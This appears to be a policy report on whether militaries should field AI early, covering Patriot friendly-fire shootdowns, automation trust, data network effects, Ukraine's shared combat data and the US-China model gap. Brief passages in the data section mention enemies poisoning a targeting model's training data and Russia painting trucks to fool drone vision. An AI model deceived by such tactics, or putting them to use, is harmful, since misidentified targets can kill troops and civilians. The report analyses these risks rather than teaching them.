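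A more basic problem for missile defence is that attacks are rare. If a fault appears on average once in a thousand uses, a drone force that flies 3,000 missions has a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. A missile-defence crew that fires 20 interceptors has a 2 per cent chance, so it could easily go to war without knowing the fault exists.

A missile-defence fault that does appear in combat can also lead to many deaths. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. Its clock had drifted by about a third of a second, so its radar searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Israel had reported the drift two weeks earlier, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Testers could have found the fault by leaving a battery switched on for four days at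 a test range. Designers who cannot risk learning from failures in service have to spend more on finding faults beforehand, as von Hippel and Tyre note of nuclear power plant designers.

### Could trials teach the same lessons?

The evidence largely supports the criticism that staged trials and limited releases teach most of the same lessons as early fielding at less risk. Von Hippel and Tyre found that within a month of installation, users noticed most of the problems that had existed from the start, which suggests that a short trial with real users would catch many of them. Years of Scarlet Dragon exercises improved the Maven Smart System, much as the RAF's trials at Biggin Hill prepared Britain for 1940. Maven's first deployment was a limited release to a few analysts who did not have to rely on it.

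Exercises can miss needs that become clear in war. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System had been through years of exercises before it became clear, during the 2026 war with Iran, that planners needed a better way to match operations to their stocks of munitions over the next 90 days.

Advocates of early fielding answer their critics, with good reason, that trials lack a thinking enemy. Von Hippel and Tyre point out that the engineers who built the first supersonic aircraft faced a hard problem, but one that would not change while they worked on it. An enemy does change the problem, as Russian forces did by jamming the Excalibur shell, and testers on a range cannot fully predict what Russian engineers will try next.

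A system fielded in peacetime does not face a thinking enemy. The 173rd Airborne Brigade could fly its drones over Italy for years without encountering Russian jamming. It would learn more from a trial in which skilled opponents tried to defeat the drones, as eight Marines did when they crept up on the surveillance system Scharre describes. Fighting a weak enemy is only a partial substitute for fighting a capable one. Militants in Somalia, for example, could do little to deceive Maven's software. American companies can also learn from the war in Ukraine by sending engineers and equipment there, without the US armed forces having to rely on that equipment.

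The case for early fielding is stronger for organisational learning, since soldiers cannot work out how to fight with drones they do not have. During an exercise in Croatia, a company commander in the 173rd sent a drone without night vision on a night surveillance mission, against the operator's advice, and lost it after 200 metres. More practice would probably have taught him not to do this. But the army could provide that practice by giving a few units plenty of drones to train with, while letting them keep their reliable equipment until the replacement works. The 173rd gave up the Raven, a simple drone that could fly a few kilometres and send back a clear picture, for a newer one that in practice could not fly as far.

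## What do early failures do to later designs and to operators' trust?

Switching costs can keep an early design in service after a better one appears, an effect economists call lock-in. Operators who saw the early design fail may also refuse to use its improved successor. The argument for early fielding depends on neither effect doing much damage.

### How an early design becomes hard to replace

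The economist W. Brian Arthur explained lock-in by increasing returns, meaning that each adoption of a technology makes it more attractive to the next buyer. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), he showed that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the best, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily reverse this.

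Suppose half the buyers of military radios prefer model A by 10 points and half prefer model B by 10 points. Every sale makes a model worth 2 points more to later buyers, because spare parts and trained users become easier to find. Buyers arrive in random order, and at first they all choose the model they prefer. But if B gets six sales ahead, its lead is worth 12 points, so even buyers who prefer A choose B, and A never sells again. The winner depends on the order in which buyers happen to arrive. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* makes the general point that such small events do not always average out. If A had gone on sale a year before B, it would probably have won without luck.

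The best-known case with a military origin is the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Its compact size suited submarines, and the US Navy developed it heavily for them in the 1950s. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) argues that this head start largely explains why light water came to dominate civil nuclear power, even though it was considered inferior to other designs. By the time those designs were ready, manufacturers and utilities had years of experience with light water.

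American utilities also bought the reactors before knowing what they would cost. The two main manufacturers sold the early plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on 14 of them. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the low prices led many utilities to underestimate the cost of later plants, which they ordered without fixed prices. The actual costs of building and running the first commercial plants became available only after utilities had ordered most of the plants that exist today.

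It is less certain that the world ended up with the wrong reactor. Nobody built the alternatives in comparable numbers, so nobody knows how good they would have become. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors and had long delays and high costs, while France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Light water also served the navy well, and the navy ran a prototype on land before the first nuclear submarine went to sea. Any harm was to civil power, which had different needs.

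In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common. They point out that an early choice can persist without doing harm, or can turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. Lock-in is an avoidable mistake only if people could have known better and chosen differently at a reasonable cost. They think avoidable lock-in requires implausible assumptions, and they dispute even the familiar story that VHS beat a better video format.

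Their objection is strong for consumer goods but weaker for weapons. In a later encyclopedia entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets lock in inferior technologies, but accepted that less is known about other settings. A defence ministry is usually the only domestic buyer, so it can pay for a switch that no individual customer would make. But it loses no customers if it keeps a bad design, and may not discover its mistake until a war. If it skipped a six-month trial that would have exposed the fault, the fault was knowable at the time.

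### What could lock in with military AI

The AI model may be the easiest part to replace. The economist Paul David found that lock-in is favoured when parts must fit together, returns increase with use, and the investment is hard to reverse. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, illustrates these conditions with railway gauges. They apply only weakly to a commercial language model on an office network, but much better to the connections between a model and its sensors, weapons and users.

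Interfaces are one example. If fifty kinds of sensor send their data in a format that suits the first targeting system, a better system must accept that format or the military must change all fifty. Operators' corrections may be just as hard to move if the supplier stores them in its own format. A contract can make this worse by leaving the supplier the rights to the data or to the interface's technical details.

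Doctrine may be even harder to change. An army that reorganised around a 20-person targeting cell, like the one in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, would soon lose the much larger staff who knew how to work without the software. It could replace the supplier fairly quickly but would need years to rebuild that staff.

Modular open architectures, which Hegseth's January memorandum requires, address part of the problem. The military publishes standard connections between components so that it can replace one without rebuilding the rest. This makes it easier to change suppliers, but the standard itself can become hard to change. If the army sets a standard in which image-recognition software reports only a box around each object and a confidence score, a later model that can also describe the object or flag it as unfamiliar would have no way to pass on that information. Open connections also don't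 preserve skills that troops no longer practise.

### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft twice during the invasion of Iraq, partly because of an early design choice. Patriot has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), John Hawley, an army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, explains that engineers adapted this mode's logic from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many friendly aircraft to misidentify.

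When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed that mode against Scuds, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step. The army considered the results a triumph, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. Afterward, the army relied more on the automatic mode and trained crews less. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found that this information was not included in operators' training or procedures.

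On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic query that asks an aircraft to identify itself, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. British investigators, in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), listed several contributory causes:

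- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about.
- The computer's criteria for a radar-homing missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq had.
- The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

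The investigators thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. They say the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007) reports less than ten seconds. The crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time, according to FlightGlobal. US Central Command found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

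Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before the system could fire. On 2 April this precaution contributed to another death. Two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile, which Hawley says was a false track caused by radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

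*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military investigation found soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. The summary came out more than 20 months after the incident, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Hawley thinks the army was wrong to recommend reprimanding the officer, because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

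The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened its assigned areas and probably stopped every one. The board blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between air-defence systems, and largely automatic operation, which did not suit a war with 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements. It recommended giving operators more control.

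Those figures show why "trust the system" was poor advice. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, so 82 per cent of its shots were at real missiles, although it shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000. At a rate of one wrongful shot per thousand flights, it would have fired 41 wrongful shots, and only 18 per cent of its shots would have been at missiles. In a war with 500 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, that higher rate would mean one wrongful shot in about 500. Whether operators should trust the same system can therefore depend on how many enemy missiles and friendly flights there are.

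The Patriot case is evidence about what happens when a military gives an automated system a new job and takes an apparent early success as proof that it works. It is hardly a case of rushing out a new weapon, since Patriot had been in service for 19 years by 2003. Twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air, according to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

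After the second shootdown, the air force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The army later revised its training and added checks on decisions to fire, but similar errors appeared in a 2006 test of new software meant to fix the problems. In 2017 the air force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots.

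### The robots that stayed behind sandbags

SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a remote-controlled machine gun, is a common example of how one failure can set a technology back by years. In January 2005 the Los Angeles Times reported in *Army’s Latest Recruits for Iraq* that the US Army would send 18 to Iraq that spring. Only three went, in 2007, and there is no record of them firing at an enemy.

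In April 2008 *Popular Mechanics* reported that the army had pulled its SWORDS robots off the battlefield after a gun moved without a command. It quoted Kevin Fahey, the army official responsible for ground equipment, as saying that after something really bad happens "it can take 10 or 20 years to try it again". In a statement reposted by the blog opswarfare (2008), the magazine soon clarified that Fahey had not meant that something that bad had happened with SWORDS. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* reported that the manufacturer called the story "an urban legend" and said the robots were still in Iraq.

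The army kept armed robots in Iraq, but they hardly moved. *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded* (2008) traces a rumour about them to three uncommanded movements, which involved a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor test on a slope. All three happened before the army certified the robot as safe, but the trade magazine National Defense reported that commanders still kept the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags. Robert Quinn, a vice president at the manufacturer, asked why the army didn't just put the gun on a tripod. He also complained that the army could not work out tactics until it had enough robots to train with, which is a fair argument for fielding more of them.

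Fahey told the same magazine that "everybody lost confidence in it". *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) reports that in August 2007 an army spokesman blamed limited funding for holding up 80 more robots. Both explanations could be true, since generals seldom fight to fund a machine they distrust. The army never fielded those 80 robots, and nearly a decade later it had no armed ground robots in service. But SWORDS was slow and did little that a soldier with a machine gun could not do, so the army might have lost interest even if the gun had never moved by itself.

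### An automatic system that pilots kept switched on

The US Air Force took much longer to field the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which takes control if the pilot is about to fly into the ground. Engineers began flight trials in the 1980s, and the system entered service in 2014. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It waits until almost the last moment when recovery is possible, then rolls the wings level and pulls up.

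The developers worried most about needless activation. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon have switched off a system that kept seizing the controls. The developers therefore ranked their aims: first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, then prevent collisions. They accepted that the system would miss some crashes so that pilots would leave it on. By 2019 the air force credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. In 2016, for example, a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

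Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* and found that most of them trusted the system. News that it had saved pilots helped build that trust. The pilots also kept what the researchers call a healthy scepticism, and tended to blame faults on hardware.

The F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system is only a partial model for military AI, because no enemy tries to deceive it and a needless pull-up is easy to recognise. Flying into the ground was a leading cause of death among F-16 pilots, and fielding a cruder version years earlier might have saved some of them if pilots had left it switched on.

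### When people trust machines too little or too much

Experiments show that seeing a good system make an error can make people less willing to use it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

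*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports a similar finding in a more military task. Volunteers looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated detector. They trusted it at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable detector. Explaining why it might make mistakes restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted. A briefing that makes troops comfortable with a system may therefore not help them judge when to ignore it.

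The opposite error is automation bias, or relying on a machine despite good reason to doubt it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave like these civilians, a short introductory course could move them from too little trust to too much.

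Over-trust is the more dangerous error when a system can kill by itself and most of what it detects is friendly, as in Iraq in 2003, but distrust is more dangerous when attacks come too fast for people to handle. Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automation, accepts that a crew facing a large salvo of missiles could be overwhelmed if it checked every shot. Leaving the decision to a person also doesn't guarantee a correct identification. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter may have shot down three American F-15Es by mistake, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*.

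### How long distrust lasts

Dietvorst and colleagues measured reactions to errors that people had just seen, so their results don't show how long distrust lasts. In the field, how long it lasts has varied widely. Project Maven's first operators disconnected its software but later tried it again, which they could do at little risk.

Distrust can last much longer when people's lives depend on the machine. In *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. These troops generally preferred crewed aircraft to drones, especially when friendly forces were under fire, although the United States had used armed drones in combat for more than a decade. Many thought a pilot overhead shared more of their danger and would understand their situation better, so early failures were not necessarily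 the reason for their preference.

Formal restrictions can remain after the people who experienced the failures have left. Probably few of the Patriot operators of 2003 were still at their consoles in 2017, but the air force's limits on when Patriot could fire were still in place. According to Hawley, the army also still trained operators too briefly and moved them to other jobs before they became expert.

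## Does data from fielded AI build a growing lead?

Even an AI system that troops distrust produces operational data, such as sensor images, operator corrections and strike results. Engineers can use the data to train a better model, which troops then use more, producing more data. Business researchers call this loop a data network effect. It gives advocates of early fielding a reason to expect the first mover's lead to grow. If the loop works in war, a rival that starts later will always have less data and a worse model.

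In the Department of War's January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth counted two decades of operational data "that no other military can replicate" among America's advantages. This is true in the sense that China cannot now collect data from the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. But American forces gathered much of that data with ordinary sensors before they had fielded much AI. The data came from twenty years of war, and they would have it whether or not they now field AI early.

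Fielding an AI model adds a record of its mistakes. If an analyst rejects a tank detection because the object is a tractor, engineers learn which image the model got wrong and what the right answer was. These corrections are valuable, but engineers could collect many of them by running the model in the background, as they could have done with Project Maven.

### Where the loop can break

A military cannot train a model on data it does not keep. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day. The chief technology officer of the navy's surface forces says the navy captures only "minuscule percentages" of it.

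Someone also has to label most saved recordings to mark what each one shows. *Messier than Oil*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that comparing countries by how much raw data they produce is misleading. In its account, the advantage goes to the country that first has data for a particular application stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. A country can gain that head start in preparing data without fielding anything.

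Labels from combat are often doubtful. After the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, analysts had damage assessments for fewer than half of the strategic targets in GAO's data. If pilots report destroying missile launchers that were actually decoys, a model trained on those reports will learn to identify decoys as launchers. More data of the same kind would reinforce the error.

Engineers may also be unable to get data that exists. Classification rules can keep it on networks they have no clearance to use, and offices sometimes withhold it for their own reasons. C4ISRNET's *Want better AI for the DoD?* (2021) describes a Pentagon team whose data requests could take months to fill, even when senior leaders made them. Some companies that labelled government data then tried to make it proprietary. Hegseth called the data advantage "meaningless" if developers and operators cannot exploit it, and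 his memorandum requires any office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office to justify the refusal to Michael, the under secretary, within seven days.

The barriers can be overcome when commanders want something badly enough. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a system the National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007 to counter roadside bombs. It combined intercepted signals with satellite images and reports from raids, and got information to troops in hours or even minutes instead of days or weeks.

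A model trained on good data may still fail when the location or the enemy changes. Maven's engineers had to cope with a change of location in 2017. Russia has painted zebra stripes on military trucks, and experts quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* think the stripes are meant to confuse computer vision, not human eyes. Models that have never seen the stripes may recognise the trucks less often. Enemies can also corrupt the training data, which Goldman and Grossman call poisoning. If engineers keep retraining a model on whatever its cameras record, an enemy could place misleading examples in view of the cameras.

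The last step, from a better model to more use, is probably the weakest in military settings. Better search engines attract more users, whose searches improve them further, but improving a targeting model does not create more battles to record. In peacetime, the model may yield almost no combat data.

### What a year's head start is worth

Suppose a model's error, *E*, falls as the amount of useful data, *D*, to the power −0.25:

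*E* = *k* ÷ *D*^0.25

Here *k* is a constant. Doubling the data then cuts error by 16 per cent, ten times as much data cuts it by 44 per cent, and 16 times as much halves it. The exponent is an assumption, but diminishing returns of roughly this kind are common in machine learning.

Now suppose that data loses half its value every six months, and that two forces collect the same amount each month. Each force's stock of useful data approaches a ceiling, because old data eventually loses value as fast as new data arrives. A force reaches 75 per cent of the ceiling after 12 months and about 94 per cent after 24. The force that began 24 months ago therefore has only 1.25 times as much useful data as the one that began 12 months ago, and its AI's error is about 5 per cent lower.

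Slower decay makes the head start more valuable:

| Time for data to lose half its value | First mover's useful data, as a multiple of its rival's | First mover's error now | First mover's error a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.25 | 5% lower | 1% lower |
| 3 years | 1.79 | 14% lower | 7% lower |
| 10 years | 1.93 | 15% lower | 9% lower |
| No decay | 2 | 16% lower | 10% lower |

The lead shrinks in every row, even when data lasts for ever, because 36 months of data is only one and a half times as much as 24. The lead would grow only if the first mover collected data faster than its rival. A latecomer that collected twice as much each month could overtake it. With a six-month half-life, the latecomer would have 1.6 times as much useful data as the first mover by the end of its first year, and an error 11 per cent lower.

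The loop could in theory supply the faster collection, since better models attract more use. But when data decays, keeping twice as much useful data means collecting twice as much every month. The loop would sustain itself only if a 16 per cent cut in error led troops to use the system twice as much. That might happen just after a model becomes good enough to rely on, but it seems unlikely to happen repeatedly.

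The first mover's data lead can be large if war comes soon after the rival starts collecting. When the rival has been collecting for one month and the first mover for 13, the first mover has about seven times as much useful data and its error is 39 per cent lower, even if data loses half its value every six months.

### How fast does data go stale?

The best measurements of how quickly data loses value come from ordinary conversation rather than war. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on old Reddit posts and tested how well it predicted the next word in newer ones. They calculated that 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text gave the same accuracy as 50 megabytes of current text. They also proved that even an unlimited supply of outdated data can be worth less than a limited amount of recent data, and that adding old data can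 make a model less accurate.

The rate at which data lost value varied widely by subject. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) found that posts about hockey and world news lost half their value in just under three years, while posts about history would take more than a century. The decline was sometimes uneven. Political posts from October 2012 lost most of their value around 2015, as the next presidential election approached and people began discussing different things.

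The half-life of battlefield data can't be inferred from Reddit, but military data probably also loses value at different rates, and sometimes suddenly. Pictures of a common tank may be useful for years, until its crews cover it with a cage against drones. Records of how drivers swerve to avoid one type of drone may be useless once the enemy switches to another. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that target-recognition models need continuous updates from the real world as enemies get better at evading them. On that evidence, six months is a plausible guess for the half-life of drone warfare data.

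### Ukraine's data and who can use it

The United States has fought mostly weaker enemies since 2001, and it watched many of them from overhead. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that data from these conflicts cannot replace Ukraine's record of intense conventional war with drones everywhere, the kind of war that most worries the Pentagon. This is a serious objection to Hegseth's claim, because data that no other military can replicate is not much of an advantage if it comes from a different kind of war than the one the Pentagon needs to prepare for.

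Ukraine has also shown that a country can get combat data without fighting or fielding anything first. In January 2026 its new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, promised to let allies train AI on Ukraine's wartime records, which he called one of its "cards" in negotiations (Hunder, *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*). Under an agreement signed on 24 August, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to the training platform, Avengers AI Labs (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Up to 12 British defence companies may train models there (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). Denmark joined in November (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026, *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI*).

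The platform holds about five million frames showing tanks, artillery, infantry, attack drones and other targets. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, cites the Ukrainian ministry's claim that a system trained on its data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of targets in real time. That would be very useful to analysts, but, as with Maven, the detection rate does not measure false alarms.

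Partners train models on Ukraine's footage without receiving it. A Ukrainian official explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers send their training code to a secure platform, which trains the model, and that they cannot copy the data. Ukraine can therefore withdraw access, and a partner that leaves loses the supply of new footage. Steckler and Winter-Levy think this supply gives Ukraine more lasting influence than handing over the data once would. Their reasoning fits the worked example, in which what a force collects now soon matters more than when it started collecting.

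The same arrangement weakens any claim that the first mover will keep its data to itself. Britain has access to data from a war in which its forces are not fighting. Russia presumably has its own footage of the same battles and could offer China similar access.

### What China can do without a war

China has not fought a war in over four decades, and some of its experts worry about this. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, studied 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. The writers complain that China lacks combat data for training AI weapons, that its exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting, and that simulations are slow and expensive. According to one naval academy article, some military data is still on paper. The writers may not have known about secret programmes, and AI has improved a lot since 2022, but they had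 little reason to exaggerate their own side's weaknesses to Chinese readers.

They also proposed three remedies: creating artificial variations of scarce recordings, using methods that learn from few examples, or adapting a model trained on a similar problem. Goldman and Grossman likewise argue that better data can make up for having less of it, and that small specialised models often match or beat large frontier models in their own field.

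Simulation should work best where engineers understand the physics. They can calculate how a known ship reflects radar from thousands of angles, including in weather that never occurred during an exercise. They are much less able to predict what frightened or inventive people will do. For example, a simulator's designers would probably not have thought of Marines somersaulting past a camera. Steckler and Winter-Levy think synthetic data cannot yet replace combat footage but is improving rapidly. Hegseth is also funding simulation through Ender's Foundry, one of his seven priority projects.

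Exercises can supply the human behaviour that simulators miss, as the Scarlet Dragon series did for Maven. China could run similar exercises, with skilled opponents trying to fool the software. Data from these exercises would not capture the fear and confusion of combat, but the United States has the same problem in preparing for a war in the western Pacific, where it has no recent combat data. The American lead from two decades of operations is therefore smaller than it might seem.

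Purchased data helps with some tasks. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 requests for AI-related products that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The military wanted ship-tracking signals, images from civilian satellites, including foreign-owned ones, and public or purchased text on foreign technology and policy. The requests don't show whether any of this data proved useful. Data from Chinese shops and city streets is less useful. CSET found that commercial data transfers poorly to military operations, and *The Geopolitics of Data* gives the example of a self-driving tank, which civilian traffic data would not help to cross shell-torn ground.

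### Data that keeps its value

A data lead should last longest when the data describes nature, because the sea does not adapt to defeat sonar. To detect a submarine, a navy needs to know how the water normally sounds and how temperature and salinity bend sound in each place and season. A rival needs years of measurements to match such a record, and it cannot easily buy them. The Chinese requests that Probasco and colleagues found include many for this kind of work, from mapping background noise to recognising targets by sonar. But navies can gather the recordings with ordinary underwater microphones, so they can build this lead by starting measurements early and continuing them for years, without fielding AI early.

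Recordings of the submarines themselves are more likely to lose their value. A submarine serves for decades, so recordings of it may stay useful for a long time, but its owner can make it quieter, as the Soviet Union did with its submarines during the Cold War.

Electronic signatures, the patterns by which a receiver identifies a particular radar or radio, fall somewhere in between. Both countries can collect them in peacetime by listening near each other's ships and aircraft, and a large library of them saves time when an unknown signal appears. Such a library will stay useful against older radars with fixed patterns. Newer radars can change their signals through software, and a careful military saves some settings for war, so its enemy may have no recording of the signals it most needs to recognise.

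## How long does a lead in military AI last?

A country can lead its rival in military AI by having better models, more computing power to train and run them, or forces that make better use of them. American companies lead in models by several months. The American lead in computing power is larger and should last longer. But neither lead helps troops until they can use the models, so a country could have both and its forces could still use AI less effectively than its rival's.

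### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score and tracks how long Chinese developers take to match the best American scores. From 2023 to the end of 2025, they were 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been about 4 months behind the best closed models since January. This is a rough guide to the national gap, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and most of the leading closed models are American.

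CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind leading US models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model, released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model only four months older.

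Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed". It found Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). The computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum notes that this figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between two models' answers. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) gives the 2023 gap as 17 per cent.

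The Arena percentage is hard to interpret because Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. A model rated 1,500 is 2.7 per cent ahead of one rated about 1,460, and people would be expected to prefer its answer about 56 per cent of the time. If every rating rose by 1,000, the percentage would shrink even though neither model had changed.

The choice of test matters even more. These are some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and for the best American model on each test:

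| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing software faults (public test) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (non-public test) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on a web browser's code | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Both models answer nearly all the mathematics questions correctly, so that test can no longer show much of a gap. Public tests can also overstate a model's ability if its training data included the questions. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, placed it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the non-public one. CAISI is part of the US government, so readers might suspect it of favouring American models, but it reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two tests.

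The same disagreement arose over Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had closed the gap with American models, though American companies might soon pull ahead again. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

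Estimates still differed widely in the autumn. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent in October, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Four to eight months seems a fair estimate for models that outsiders can test, probably nearer eight for long and difficult tasks. None of these measurements covers models that a company has built but not released.

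### Distillation

Distillation helps a follower stay close to the leader. Developers train a weaker "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers or demonstrations, without needing the teacher's code. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. The student cannot gain all of the teacher's abilities this way, and its developers still need computing power.

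In September 2026 US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The US Commerce Department had made similar complaints to Chinese officials at a meeting in Chengdu in July. According to a US official familiar with the talks, the Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

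Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, and a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of the apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Prominent American developers, in turn, build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

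Reliance on distillation affects how long a lead can last. A developer that depends on it has to wait for someone else's breakthrough, as the Shanghai researchers themselves warned, so it can more easily stay a few months behind the leader than overtake it.

### How quickly models become obsolete

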